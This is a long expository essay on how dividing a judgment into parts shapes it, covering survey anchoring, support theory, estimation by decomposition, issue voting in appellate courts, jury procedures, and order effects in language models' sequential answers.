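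Researchers randomly varied the first amount that respondents to the AHEAD survey were asked about in questions on monthly spending. As that amount rose from $500 to $5,000, the median estimate rose from about $860 to $1,490. Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998), in *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, suggest that a question about $5,000 makes an amount near $5,000 seem possible, at least for a moment, or that people take the figure as a clue to a reasonable answer. Estimates of savings balances shifted less, probably because people knew their balances better than their spending.

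Hurd examined the role of knowledge more directly using a 1996 experiment on house values with 7,387 people. Earlier in the interview, the person in each household who knew most about the finances had stated the value of the house, while the others had not. Both groups then answered bracket questions that started at $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. The first group showed no anchoring, since they only had to remember their earlier answer. Among the others, raising the first amount from $100,000 to $150,000 raised the estimated median from about $92,000 to $100,000. The true median was probably about $90,000, so the higher starting amount made the estimate less accurate.

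People also gave higher values when the interviewer asked "Would it be more than" a certain amount than when she asked whether it would be less or more. People are slightly more inclined to say yes than no, and every yes to the one-sided question leads to a higher amount.

Even an anchor that never changes can distort a trend. Among shareholders who stated a figure, the median holding rose 44%, from $18,000 in the first round of the Health and Retirement Study to $26,000 in the second. The bracket questions started at $25,000 both times. That was above the typical holding in the first round and pulled the bracketed estimates up, but it was about right in the second and did not shift them. The bracketed households therefore seemed to have gained less than the others. Hurd recommended starting each respondent at a random amount, so that analysts can estimate the anchor's effect and correct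 for it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had put it more strongly in 1993, saying it was "criminally negligent" to collect bracket answers without varying the anchors.

Economists use similar questions to estimate what people would pay for things without a market price, such as clean air. In *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998) found that yes/no questions about a stated amount led to higher average estimates than asking people to name a figure. The same happened with questions of fact, so the difference can't come only from people trying to look generous. Researchers can't check the answers against what a person would truly pay, so the error carries over into whatever they calculate from them. In *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, Burone and Leitner (2025) trace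 this error from answers about health to a measure of people's overall well-being.

### Unpacking a possibility into its parts

People can divide a set of possible causes or outcomes, just as bracket questions divide a range of amounts, and the list they use affects how likely each one seems. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this with *fault trees*, diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their tree covered the reasons a car won't start. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and some saw a tree with three branches missing.

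| | Full tree | Starter, ignition and mischief missing | Battery, fuel and engine missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starter | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel | 19 | 31 | – |
| Ignition | 14 | – | 34 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | – |
| Mischief | 5 | – | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| *Figure for "all other problems" that would match the full tree* | *8* | *47* | *61* |

When a branch was missing, people should have assigned its failures to "all other problems", but they assigned most of them to the remaining branches. Car mechanics made the same mistake, so ignorance of cars wasn't the only cause. In another version, the researchers split one branch into two, and people assigned more failures to the pair than to the single branch. Edward Hirt and John Castellan objected in 1988 that the categories were ambiguous. Someone with no ignition branch might reasonably count some ignition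 faults as battery trouble, which would explain part of the shift even if nobody had forgotten about ignition faults.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results, *support theory*, in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of one hypothesis rather than its alternative is

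P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)].

Replacing a general description with a list of its parts usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities or makes them more vivid. Suppose a driver gives "the battery" a support of 3 and "something else" a support of 2, so she puts the chance of a flat battery at 3/5, or 60%. A mechanic then mentions fuel, ignition and other faults separately, and she gives them 1.5, 1 and 1.5. The alternatives now add up to 4, so her estimate for a flat battery falls to 3/7, or 43%, even though she has learned nothing new about her car.

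Whether unpacking improves a judgment depends on whether the original estimate was too low or too high. Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. The students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so splitting helped. For unnatural causes, splitting raised the estimate from 32% to 53%, which made it much worse because the true figure was about 8%.

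Costello and Watts report the same kind of excess in experiments where people judged the chance of an event such as cold weather, and also the chances of cold weather with rain and cold weather without rain. The last two should add up to the first, because cold weather always comes either with or without rain. Across several sets of events, they added up to between 20 and 43 percentage points more than the first.

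Their explanation relies on random errors and requires no change in what people think of. Suppose people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting, and misread each case with probability *d*. An event with a true probability *P* then gets an average estimate of (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*, because the errors move the average towards 0.5. If the event is split into two parts, the estimates for the parts include the added *d* twice, while the estimate for the whole includes it once. The parts therefore add up to *d* more than the whole on average, and the excess grows with the number of parts. The model also predicts that the excess will vanish when two sums that should be equal contain the same number of estimates. For any two events, probability theory requires that the chances of each add up to the chance of both plus the chance of at least one. Both sides have two estimates, so the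 errors should cancel, and in the experiments the two sides were almost equal on average.

Support theory and the error model can both apply, but neither explains why unpacking a category sometimes lowers its judged probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged a category less likely when its description listed only atypical examples followed by "or any other". The atypical examples apparently drew attention away from the typical ones.

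*Partition dependence* is a related effect, in which people start by giving each category an equal share and don't adjust enough. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that it was weaker when people knew more about the subject. For example, suppose an investor thinks a share index has a 20% chance of rising by more than 10%, but she gives half the weight to that view and half to an equal split. If a form lists two ranges, above and below 10%, she writes (50% + 20%)/2, or 35%. If it lists four ranges, with the lower one cut into three, she writes (25% + 20%)/2, or 22.5%.

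The number of groups into which a question divides the population can change a study's conclusions. Two research teams had reached contradictory conclusions about how accurately Americans perceive the chances of moving to a higher income group. One team had divided the population into thirds and the other into fifths. *How should we measure Americans' perceptions of socioeconomic mobility* describes experiments that reproduced both results and then exchanged the two divisions, which significantly altered both teams' findings.

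### Estimating a number from its parts

Splitting an estimate into parts works best when a person has almost no idea of the whole but knows something about the parts. In 1975 J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon asked people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in a year. Some people guessed directly. Others estimated quantities such as the number of families, the share that owned a Polaroid camera and the packs each one used, and the researchers multiplied these estimates together. The multiplied estimates were more accurate than the direct guesses, especially for quantities people knew little about.

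Donald MacGregor and Armstrong looked for the limits of this advantage in 1994. They reanalysed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Decomposition had improved accuracy on the nine where the answer was a very large number and people were very uncertain about it, but not on the other six. New experiments with 280 people showed the same pattern, and decomposition often made estimates of the more familiar quantities worse.

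The reason is the way errors combine. Suppose someone multiplies four estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4. (On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four equal errors produce twice the error of one.) That is much better than a direct guess that would have been wrong by a factor of 30, but worse than one that would have been within a factor of 2. If all four estimates err in the same direction, nothing cancels and the product is wrong by a factor of 16.

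The problem also has to be divided well. In 1988 MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave people different amounts of help with such problems, from none to a complete list of steps with instructions for combining them. Accuracy generally improved as the help became more structured. In most of these experiments an expert designed the decomposition, so people who have to invent their own may gain less.

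### Scoring the parts and combining them

People who assess a patient or a job applicant can combine the information in their heads or use a fixed formula, which psychologists call *mechanical combination*. Comparisons of the two methods go back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that experts were clearly better in only a small minority. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues looked at hiring and admissions. They found that predictions of job performance had a correlation of 0.44 with later results when a formula combined the information, and 0.28 when an expert did.

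In these studies the expert and the formula usually have the same information, so the studies test the rule for combining it rather than the value of dividing the judgment. A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn comes closer to testing both. Three doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. They rated several features of each slide and then the overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived. The feature ratings did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them, so the doctors had recorded useful information that was lost when they formed their overall judgments.

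Much of the benefit seems to come from treating every case alike. In 2020 Martin Yu and Kuncel compared experts' assessments of job candidates with 10,000 formulas with randomly chosen weights. In two of their three samples every formula beat the experts, and in the third 77% did. An expert may have good reasons to give leadership more weight for one candidate than for the next, but on average these adjustments made the assessments less accurate. A formula is at a disadvantage when a case has a rare but decisive feature, as in Meehl's example of a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg.

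In the 1950s, Kahneman redesigned the interview for recruits to the Israeli army. Interviewers had previously formed a general impression. He told them to ask factual questions about six traits and to score each trait before going on to the next. When they complained that this turned them into robots, he let them close their eyes at the end and give an intuitive overall score as well. The sum of the six trait scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old interviews had, and the overall score did just as well as the sum.

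The *mediating assessments protocol* applies this idea to large decisions in organisations, such as whether to buy another company. Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony set it out in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from Kahneman and Sibony's later book *Noise*, written with Cass Sunstein, describes it as a way to reduce unwanted variation between judgments. The decision-makers proceed as follows:

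1. They agree in advance on a short list of assessments that matter, such as the target company's finances, its technology and how well its staff would fit in.
2. Different people assess each one separately, where possible by comparison with similar cases, for example by placing the deal among the best tenth of recent ones.
3. At the decision meeting, the group takes one assessment at a time. Members write down their own ratings, discuss the differences and then rate it again.
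4. Only when all the ratings are on display does the group discuss the decision as a whole, and it may then use its intuition.

Keeping the assessors apart protects against the halo effect, and the private ratings keep the first speaker from anchoring the others. The last step drops the fixed formula that did well in the hiring studies. A company that makes one large acquisition in a decade has no record of outcomes from which to calculate weights, although the results with random weights suggest that even a simple average might do better than discussion. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony say they drew inspiration from research on hiring, where employers make many similar decisions and can later see how people performed, so applying that research to a merger is an extrapolation.

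The protocol also reverses NIH's order, which starts with an overall score. The army interviews only indirectly support putting the overall judgment last, because Kahneman compared his interviewers with earlier ones who had not scored the traits. The improvement could have come from scoring the traits, asking factual questions or delaying the overall judgment.

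## What courts show about deciding issue by issue

Courts decide many similar cases, often question by question, and publish many of their answers. These answers show how deciding this way can change who wins, but rarely which result was right, because nobody has an independent record of who was guilty or liable.

### Two Supreme Court cases, vote by vote

Appellate judges review lower-court decisions in panels. Legal scholars call the two procedures in the doctrinal paradox *outcome voting* (conclusion-based) and *issue voting* (premise-based).

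The U.S. Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) concerned a confession made in federal prison. A fellow inmate, who was a paid FBI informant posing as a gangster, brought up the murder of Oreste Fulminante's 11-year-old stepdaughter and offered to protect Fulminante from other prisoners if he told the truth. Fulminante confessed, and an Arizona jury heard the confession and convicted him. The judge sentenced him to death. Arizona's highest court then ordered a new trial without the confession, and the state appealed.

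The nine justices considered three questions. Was the confession coerced? If so, could using it at trial ever be a *harmless error*, meaning a mistake that made no difference to the verdict? If it could, was it harmless in this case?

| Justices | Coercion? | Can the error ever be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on the justice's own views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
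| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no opinion | no |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–4) | no (5–3) | no (5–4) |

If every justice had voted for the outcome that followed from his or her own answers, the conviction would have stood. Kennedy thought the confession was voluntary, but he accepted the majority's contrary finding to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. He then joined the four justices who thought the confession had done harm, and his vote gave Fulminante a new trial.

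The result also depended on which justices answered the later questions. White and his three allies believed that a coerced confession could never be harmless, so they had no need to assess the harm, but they did. If those four had not voted on the last question, Kennedy would have lost three to one, and issue voting would have upheld the conviction. If instead every justice had stopped once their own reasoning settled the case, only five would have reached the second question. Four of them would have answered that the error can never be harmless, and Fulminante would have won on a rule that most of the court rejected.

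The U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc.* (1949) by counting the justices' votes on the outcome rather than on each issue. An insurance company from Washington, D.C., had sued a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes "between Citizens of different States", but the Supreme Court had decided in 1804 that citizens of the District of Columbia did not qualify under a law with similar wording. In 1940, Congress passed a law that opened the federal courts to them in such disputes. The law was valid if either of two arguments succeeded.

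| Justices | Is the District a "State" for this purpose? | Is Congress's power to govern the District enough? | Law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | no | yes | yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | yes | no | yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| Majority | no (7–2) | no (6–3) | yes (5–4) |

The law survived although the court had rejected both arguments for it. Frankfurter objected that minorities had combined to produce a result that "differing majorities of the Court find insupportable", but no justice gave way. Rutledge thought Jackson's argument so harmful that he would rather have left the courts closed to District citizens than accept it, but their votes were counted together because both upheld the law.

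Fulminante had to win on several points, while the insurer needed only one. Rogers (1991) explains in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong* that the two situations have the same logical form, because a claim that succeeds on either of two grounds fails only if both fail.

### How often judges give way

Rogers identified about 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have affected the result by accepting the majority's view on an issue, but no justice did so in any of them. Rogers (1996), *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, reports only two votes of this kind, both in one 1971 case, before White cast one in 1989 and Kennedy cast another in *Fulminante*.

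White's vote came in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas*, about whether a company could make a state pay for cleaning up pollution. Five justices thought the statute allowed this and five thought the Constitution permitted such a statute, but only four thought both. White disagreed with the majority's reading of the statute but accepted it and voted against the state, which decided the case. Scalia, who was in the minority on the Constitution, followed his own view and voted for the state. Neither justice explained why he had or hadn't deferred to the majority.

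Rogers's count shows that justices who explain their disagreements nearly always vote for the outcome their own reasoning supports. It can't include justices who disagreed on one point but joined the majority's opinion without saying so. It also doesn't show how often the two methods conflict, because Rogers started with cases in which the justices had divided over the reasons.

A federal appeals court debated the choice openly in 2015. David Post, a law professor, describes the case in *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. A property company had accused a supermarket owner of filing baseless objections to keep out a competitor. The company needed to show that it had the right to sue and that the supermarket owner was not legally immune. Judge Fuentes accepted both points, Judge Ambro rejected the first, and Judge Greenberg rejected the second.

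Ambro then accepted his colleagues' view on the right to sue and voted for the property company. He argued that otherwise the court would have ruled against the party that had won on every issue, and its published reasons would not have supported its judgment. Greenberg replied that two of the three judges thought the supermarket owner should win.

### Which procedure a court should use

Post and the economist Steven Salop had argued for issue voting years earlier. Lower courts have to apply an appellate court's answers to later cases, and outcome voting can leave them with a result that no majority's reasoning supports. Rogers countered that judges who vote against their own conclusions without a good justification make the court's decisions arbitrary. Post and Salop were still not persuaded in *Issues and Outcomes, Guidance, and Indeterminacy* (1996) that courts should always use outcome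 voting.

In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argue that neither method is always better. They recommend a *metavote*, in which the judges discuss the choice of method and then vote on it. The judges would consider whether the result or the reasons matter more in the case, how serious the consequences are, whether the issues are independent, and how much guidance lower courts need.

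In a later paper, *The Many as One* (2004), Kornhauser and Sager develop the distinction between results and reasons with an example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better, and Jane wants it because it is closer. Lisa wants a rib restaurant for its food, which Jane also thinks is better. If the friends voted on reasons, they would decide that food matters most and that the rib restaurant has the better food. They would then go where only Lisa wants to go. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that the friends should count their choices of restaurant, because each has the final say over her own preferences. Reasons matter more in a judgment about whether a contract exists, because that judgment can be wrong.

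In *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, Nash agrees that the method should vary but objects that judges may disagree just as much in a metavote on which method to use. He proposes clearer rules that would apply to every subject. The supermarket case illustrates his worry. Issue voting won two to one because Fuentes sided with Ambro on the method. But Fuentes and Greenberg each supported the method that produced the result he wanted. A metavote held after the judges know one another's views can become a second vote on the outcome.

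Issue voting also requires the judges to agree on what counts as an issue. *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton, 2025) discusses an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which one judge thinks the police coerced a confession, another thinks the court chose the jury improperly, and a third finds nothing wrong. Neither complaint has a majority, so the defendant loses if the judges vote on each one separately. If they vote instead on whether the defendant was treated unfairly, the defendant wins two to one.

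Rich and Knowlton argue that the paradox is less serious for courts than for other groups, because courts publish their reasons as well as their results. In one Canadian case, nine judges wrote four opinions. Later courts can use the points on which a majority agreed, even if those points did not determine the outcome. This helps people in later cases, but it doesn't change whether a defendant such as Fulminante gets a new trial.

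If a case has a right answer, the better method depends partly on which mistakes matter more. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz analysed this problem in 2006. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract is valid and whether the defendant broke it. Each judge has a 70% chance of being right on each question, independently of the other judges and the other question.

| The truth | Issue voting finds liability | Outcome voting finds liability |
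|---|---|---|
| Valid and broken | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% |

Issue voting leads courts to hold more defendants liable, both those who truly are and those who aren't. If every defendant who isn't liable belongs in the middle row, issue voting produces more correct verdicts overall once about 30% of defendants are truly liable.

### Deciding liability before damages

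Trial courts also divide cases. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and listed the structure of the trial and the verdicts available to jurors among the factors that consistently affected decisions.

In an injury case, a judge can hold a *split trial*, in which the jury first decides whether the defendant is liable and hears about the damages only if it finds that he is. Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan estimated in 1963 that splitting saved about 20% of trial time in a federal court in Illinois, since a verdict for the defendant makes the rest of the trial unnecessary. Splitting may also change who wins. Maurice Rosenberg reported in 1965 that defendants won 42% of ordinary personal injury trials and 79% of split ones.

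That gap may exaggerate the effect. A judge has more reason to split a trial when the defendant has a strong argument on liability, and such defendants would win more often anyway. Experiments with mock juries avoid this problem because the researchers choose the procedure. Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens found in 1990 that juries in a toxic waste case favoured the plaintiffs less often when they decided the issues separately, but gave larger awards to the plaintiffs who won.

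Both results make sense if jurors in an ordinary trial compromise. A juror who doubts that the defendant was at fault may agree to a verdict for a badly injured plaintiff in return for a smaller award. In a split trial, jurors have to decide liability before they can bargain over the amount, and without hearing how much the plaintiff has suffered.

Splitting a trial therefore helps jurors follow the law when an injury's severity has no bearing on fault. But some evidence bears on both fault and severity, as when the injuries indicate how fast a car was going. In a 1985 trial in Ohio, a federal judge had jurors decide first whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects. They found that the plaintiffs had not proved it, which defeated hundreds of claims without the jury considering whether the manufacturer had behaved badly. The plaintiffs complained that splitting the issues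 had made the trial artificially sterile, but an appeals court upheld the procedure.

Philadelphia courts long used the opposite order for many asbestos claims. Jurors first decided whether asbestos had made the plaintiff ill and what the damages were, and only then which companies were responsible. Once the parties knew the amount, they could often settle.

### Special verdicts and question trails

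A jury normally returns a *general verdict*, such as guilty or liable, without giving reasons. In a *special verdict*, it answers factual questions and the judge applies the law to the answers. American federal judges can ask for either a special verdict or a general verdict with answers to particular questions in civil cases.

Courts have been more cautious in criminal cases. In 1968 a federal jury in Boston convicted the paediatrician Benjamin Spock of conspiring to encourage resistance to the military draft. The judge had asked the jury for a general verdict and for answers to ten yes/no questions. An appeals court overturned the conviction the next year, partly because the questions could lead jurors step by step to a guilty verdict they might have refused to give if asked only for a general verdict.

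In an experiment Jeff Greenberg and colleagues reported in 1986, mock jurors who considered the possible verdicts in a murder case from harshest to most lenient chose harsher verdicts than those who considered them in the opposite order. Both groups had the same evidence and the same available verdicts, so this is path dependence within a single judgment.

Judges in England, New Zealand and Australia often give jurors a written *question trail*, which English lawyers usually call a route to verdict. Jurors use it in private and announce only their final verdict. For a man who admits hitting someone but claims self-defence, a simplified English version might read:

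1. Are you sure that he did not genuinely believe he needed to defend himself? If yes, the verdict is guilty. If no, go to question 2.
2. Are you sure that he used more force than was reasonable in the situation as he believed it to be? If yes, the verdict is guilty. If no, the verdict is not guilty.

Jurors often need such help. Warren Young, Neil Cameron and Yvette Tinsley interviewed jurors from 48 New Zealand trials in the late 1990s and found fairly fundamental misunderstandings of the law in 35 of them. In a 2010 study by Cheryl Thomas, English jurors watched a simulated trial and heard the judge's directions on self-defence. Only 31% of those who just heard the directions fully understood them, compared with 48% of those who also received a written summary.

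Thomas tested a written summary rather than a question trail, so her results show the benefit of written guidance but not of splitting the decision. In 2002, Carolyn Semmler and Neil Brewer tested a flow chart, which is closer to a question trail, and found that it helped mock jurors understand directions on self-defence. Benjamin Spivak and colleagues later tested trails that turned the law into questions about the facts of the case, and found that these trails helped people in Australia and New Zealand apply the law correctly.

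Researchers can tell whether jurors in these experiments reached the right answer by checking whether they followed the law. Understanding the law better won't necessarily shift verdicts in one direction, because some jurors may have misunderstood it in the defendant's favour and others in the prosecution's.

### The conjunction problem

Written questions can help jurors understand each element of a claim but leave them unsure how to combine the answers. In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that each element is more likely than not true. Suppose a driver is 60% likely to have been careless and 60% likely to have caused the injury. Each element passes, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the driver is probably not liable. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this *conjunction problem* well known in 1977.

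If 100 such cases reached court, a jury that tested each element separately would find for every plaintiff and be wrong in 64 cases. A jury that tested the claim as a whole would reject every claim and be wrong in 36.

The simplest solution is to apply the test to the whole claim. The plaintiff would then need an average probability of about 71% on each of two independent elements, or 87% on each of five. Critics object that this makes the standard for each element depend on how many elements lawmakers happened to divide the claim into.

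Some scholars reply that real elements are seldom independent. Evidence that a driver was speeding, for example, makes it more likely both that he was careless and that he caused the crash. If two elements are each 60% likely, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so dependence may remove the problem or make it worse. Asking jurors to assume the first element when they consider the second doesn't guarantee a solution either, because if they still put the second at 60%, the probability of both is again 36%.

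Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors should compare the parties' explanations of the evidence as wholes. Edward Cheng proposed a version in 2013 that uses probabilities and compares the plaintiff's story with each alternative separately. In the driver's case, the possibilities are:

| | Caused the injury | Did not cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 36% | 24% |
| Not careless | 24% | 16% |

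The plaintiff wins because 36% is higher than the probability of any single alternative. But the driver is not liable under any of the three alternatives, which together are 64% likely. Cheng's rule makes the verdict agree with the separate tests in this case, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong verdicts.

Kevin Clermont rejects multiplying the figures. He treats them as degrees of truth rather than probabilities, so a claim is as strong as its weakest element, which here is 60%. This works better for vague questions, such as how careless someone was, than for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the driver hit the plaintiff.

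Saul Levmore suggested in 2001 that voting rules may offset the problem. If all or nearly all jurors must find each element more likely than not, most of them may put its probability well above 50%, and their combined judgment may be stronger still. This protection is weaker if jurors all rely on the same misleading evidence, or if a bare majority can decide.

### One verdict after another

When a jury hears several cases in a row, its verdict in one may affect its verdict in the next. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019) studied more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in the 18th and 19th centuries. After accounting for some juries being more inclined to convict than others, they found that a guilty verdict raised the chance of another in the next case by 6.7% to 14.1%.

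This concerns successive cases, usually with different defendants and evidence, rather than parts of one judgment, so it doesn't show that answering one question about a defendant changes the answer to the next.

In *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson found that the effect came mainly from the most recent case and from pairs of similar cases, and did not depend on how experienced the jury was. They suggest that jurors may have wanted to treat comparable cases consistently, or that the emotional effect of one case lasted into the next. Most earlier research on sequences of decisions, including studies they cite of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, had found the opposite pattern, in which a decision one way makes the next more likely to go the other way.

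## Language models answering questions in sequence

Researchers can easily test how a language model's first answer affects its later ones by writing a different first answer into the conversation and keeping everything else the same. They can't do this with a jury, because they can't rerun its day with the first verdict reversed. If the model's internal workings are open to inspection, researchers can also trace how one answer affects the next.

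### Forcing the first answer

Armstrong's experiment covered 120 subjects: 30 activities (including chess), 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups. Each subject had six yes/no questions, such as whether a food is a fruit, is healthy or is a snack. Asking every two questions in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per subject, or 3,600 in all. Armstrong tested 22 downloadable models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts) and told each one to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey.

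He measured the effect in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. If ℓ is the log-odds of a yes to the second question, the *coupling* of the pair is

ℓ(after a first answer of Yes) − ℓ(after a first answer of No).

A positive coupling means that the first answer makes the second more likely to agree with it. A coupling of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%, but a 99% chance only to 99.6%. This matters because, in two thirds of the tests on models trained to follow instructions, the model gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 99% when asked the second question alone.

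Even so, the first answer changed the probability of a yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. In 15 of the 19 instruction-trained models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so someone who expects a model to repeat its first answer would often be wrong about the direction of the effect.

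### One direction inside the model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in successive layers. Armstrong ran each conversation as far as the first answer, once with Yes and once with No, and subtracted one list from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of these lists, which he calls the question's *commitment direction*. He calculated it before the model was given a second question, yet pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model.

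He then averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction for each model and removed it by replacing the model's value along that direction with its average value, at every token across a band of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, whereas removing a random direction from the same layers left at least 75%. Because he changed the model directly, this is better evidence than a correlation that the effect depends on the shared direction.

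When Armstrong added a fixed amount along the same direction, some second questions became more likely to get a yes and others a no. Instruction training raised the share of questions with a reversed response from 0% to 14%, from 0% to 49% and from 21% to 43% in the three models he could compare before and after that training. In a later release of one of these models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share was 96%.

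The effect in that release also depended heavily on the prompt. Only 12% of its pairs had a positive coupling when Armstrong told it to answer as a survey respondent, compared with 81% when he told it to be a helpful assistant. A tester who has measured the effect under one prompt therefore can't correct for it under another by subtracting a constant.

Removing the direction isn't a safe remedy either. Armstrong found a version of the procedure that barely affected how well most of the models predicted ordinary text, but it reversed 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to questions asked on their own, and 34% of Qwen3-4B's. The direction seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answer without this side effect.

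Armstrong wrote the first answers himself, including some the model would almost never have given, and a model's own answers may affect later ones differently. The questions were short, with only two possible answers, and most asked for an opinion or a classification. He switched off the reasoning that Qwen3 models can write out before they answer. A model that reasons at length might reconsider its first answer or build on it, but this experiment didn't test which.

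### Answers too certain to reveal a mechanism

Kang looked for the mechanism by checking the answers against the QQ equality, which many human polls satisfy. The audit tested one model, again Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 without reasoning, on 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from real surveys. Kang recorded the probability of each answer to the first question, then wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Repeating this with the questions reversed gave two sets of percentages, like those a pollster would get by asking half of a sample in each order.

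A poll works because respondents differ, but the model's answers hardly varied. Kang called a pair *saturated* if one answer had a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. When Kang directly instructed the model to evaluate the question, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. For eight pairs, Kang could also tell the model to answer as a survey respondent in a particular year, and seven of those pairs were saturated.

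Answers given with certainty fit too many explanations. Suppose a model always says yes to each of two questions when it gets them separately. Asked both in sequence, it will say yes twice, whether it copies its first answer always, half the time or never. The two answers agree in either order, so the QQ equality holds exactly, even if the model ignores its first answer. If the answers switch completely when the order changes, the equality can fail by as much as 100 percentage points, and more than one kind of asymmetry could cause that. In Kang's direct test, the equality held for five pairs of questions and failed for 13.

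Arbitrary details of the format also changed the results. In 13 pairs, the possible answers were labelled A and B, and swapping the letters changed whether the equality held for four of the pairs. In one pair, asking a particular question first made the two answers disagree 56 percentage points less often under one labelling and 92 percentage points more often under the other. Kang recommends checking that a model's answers vary enough, and testing both labellings, before drawing conclusions about how it answers. Armstrong's method works better with near-certain answers, because log-odds still change when a probability is close to 0% or 100% and because he tested the mechanism by altering it.

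### Question order in a simulated survey

Some researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents, and an order effect can then distort a finding about the public. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 843 Americans who had rated their support for affordable housing on a four-point scale. Each respondent rated a proposed project an eighth of a mile from their home and another two miles away, in random order. People supported the nearer project less, and the drop was 0.285 points larger for homeowners than for renters.

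Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human difference between owners and renters, at 0.242 points, but that figure averages two results that were each far from the human one. Changing the order of the two projects shifted the model's difference by 0.367 points. Since each order had the same number of simulated respondents, the difference must have been about 0.06 points when the near project came first and 0.43 when the far one did.

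Among the people, order shifted the figure by only 0.036 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the model was more sensitive to order than people were. Unlike Armstrong's design, theirs can't separate the effect of reading the first set of questions from the effect of answering it.

Asking a model to explain its choice also changed the choice more often when the explanation came first. When Qwen 2.5 14B explained after choosing, 3.6% of its choices differed from those it made without explaining, compared with 20.6% when it explained first. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 1.4% and 35.3%. These figures can't show whether explaining first improved the choices, because a question about one's own support for housing has no correct answer.

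### Instructions spread over several messages

A model may also commit to an answer too early when a user supplies the facts of a task one at a time, even though the user isn't asking sub-questions. The model often proposes a full answer before it has all the facts, and that answer stays in its context.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, a simulated user first asks how long it will take the boy to be ready, then reveals one fact per message. The conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so the model could have several chances to answer.

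The 15 models still scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, lost about as much as the others. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's better attempts at a given task were only about 15% worse than with the whole instruction, but the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. In a smaller test with two of the models, dividing the instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

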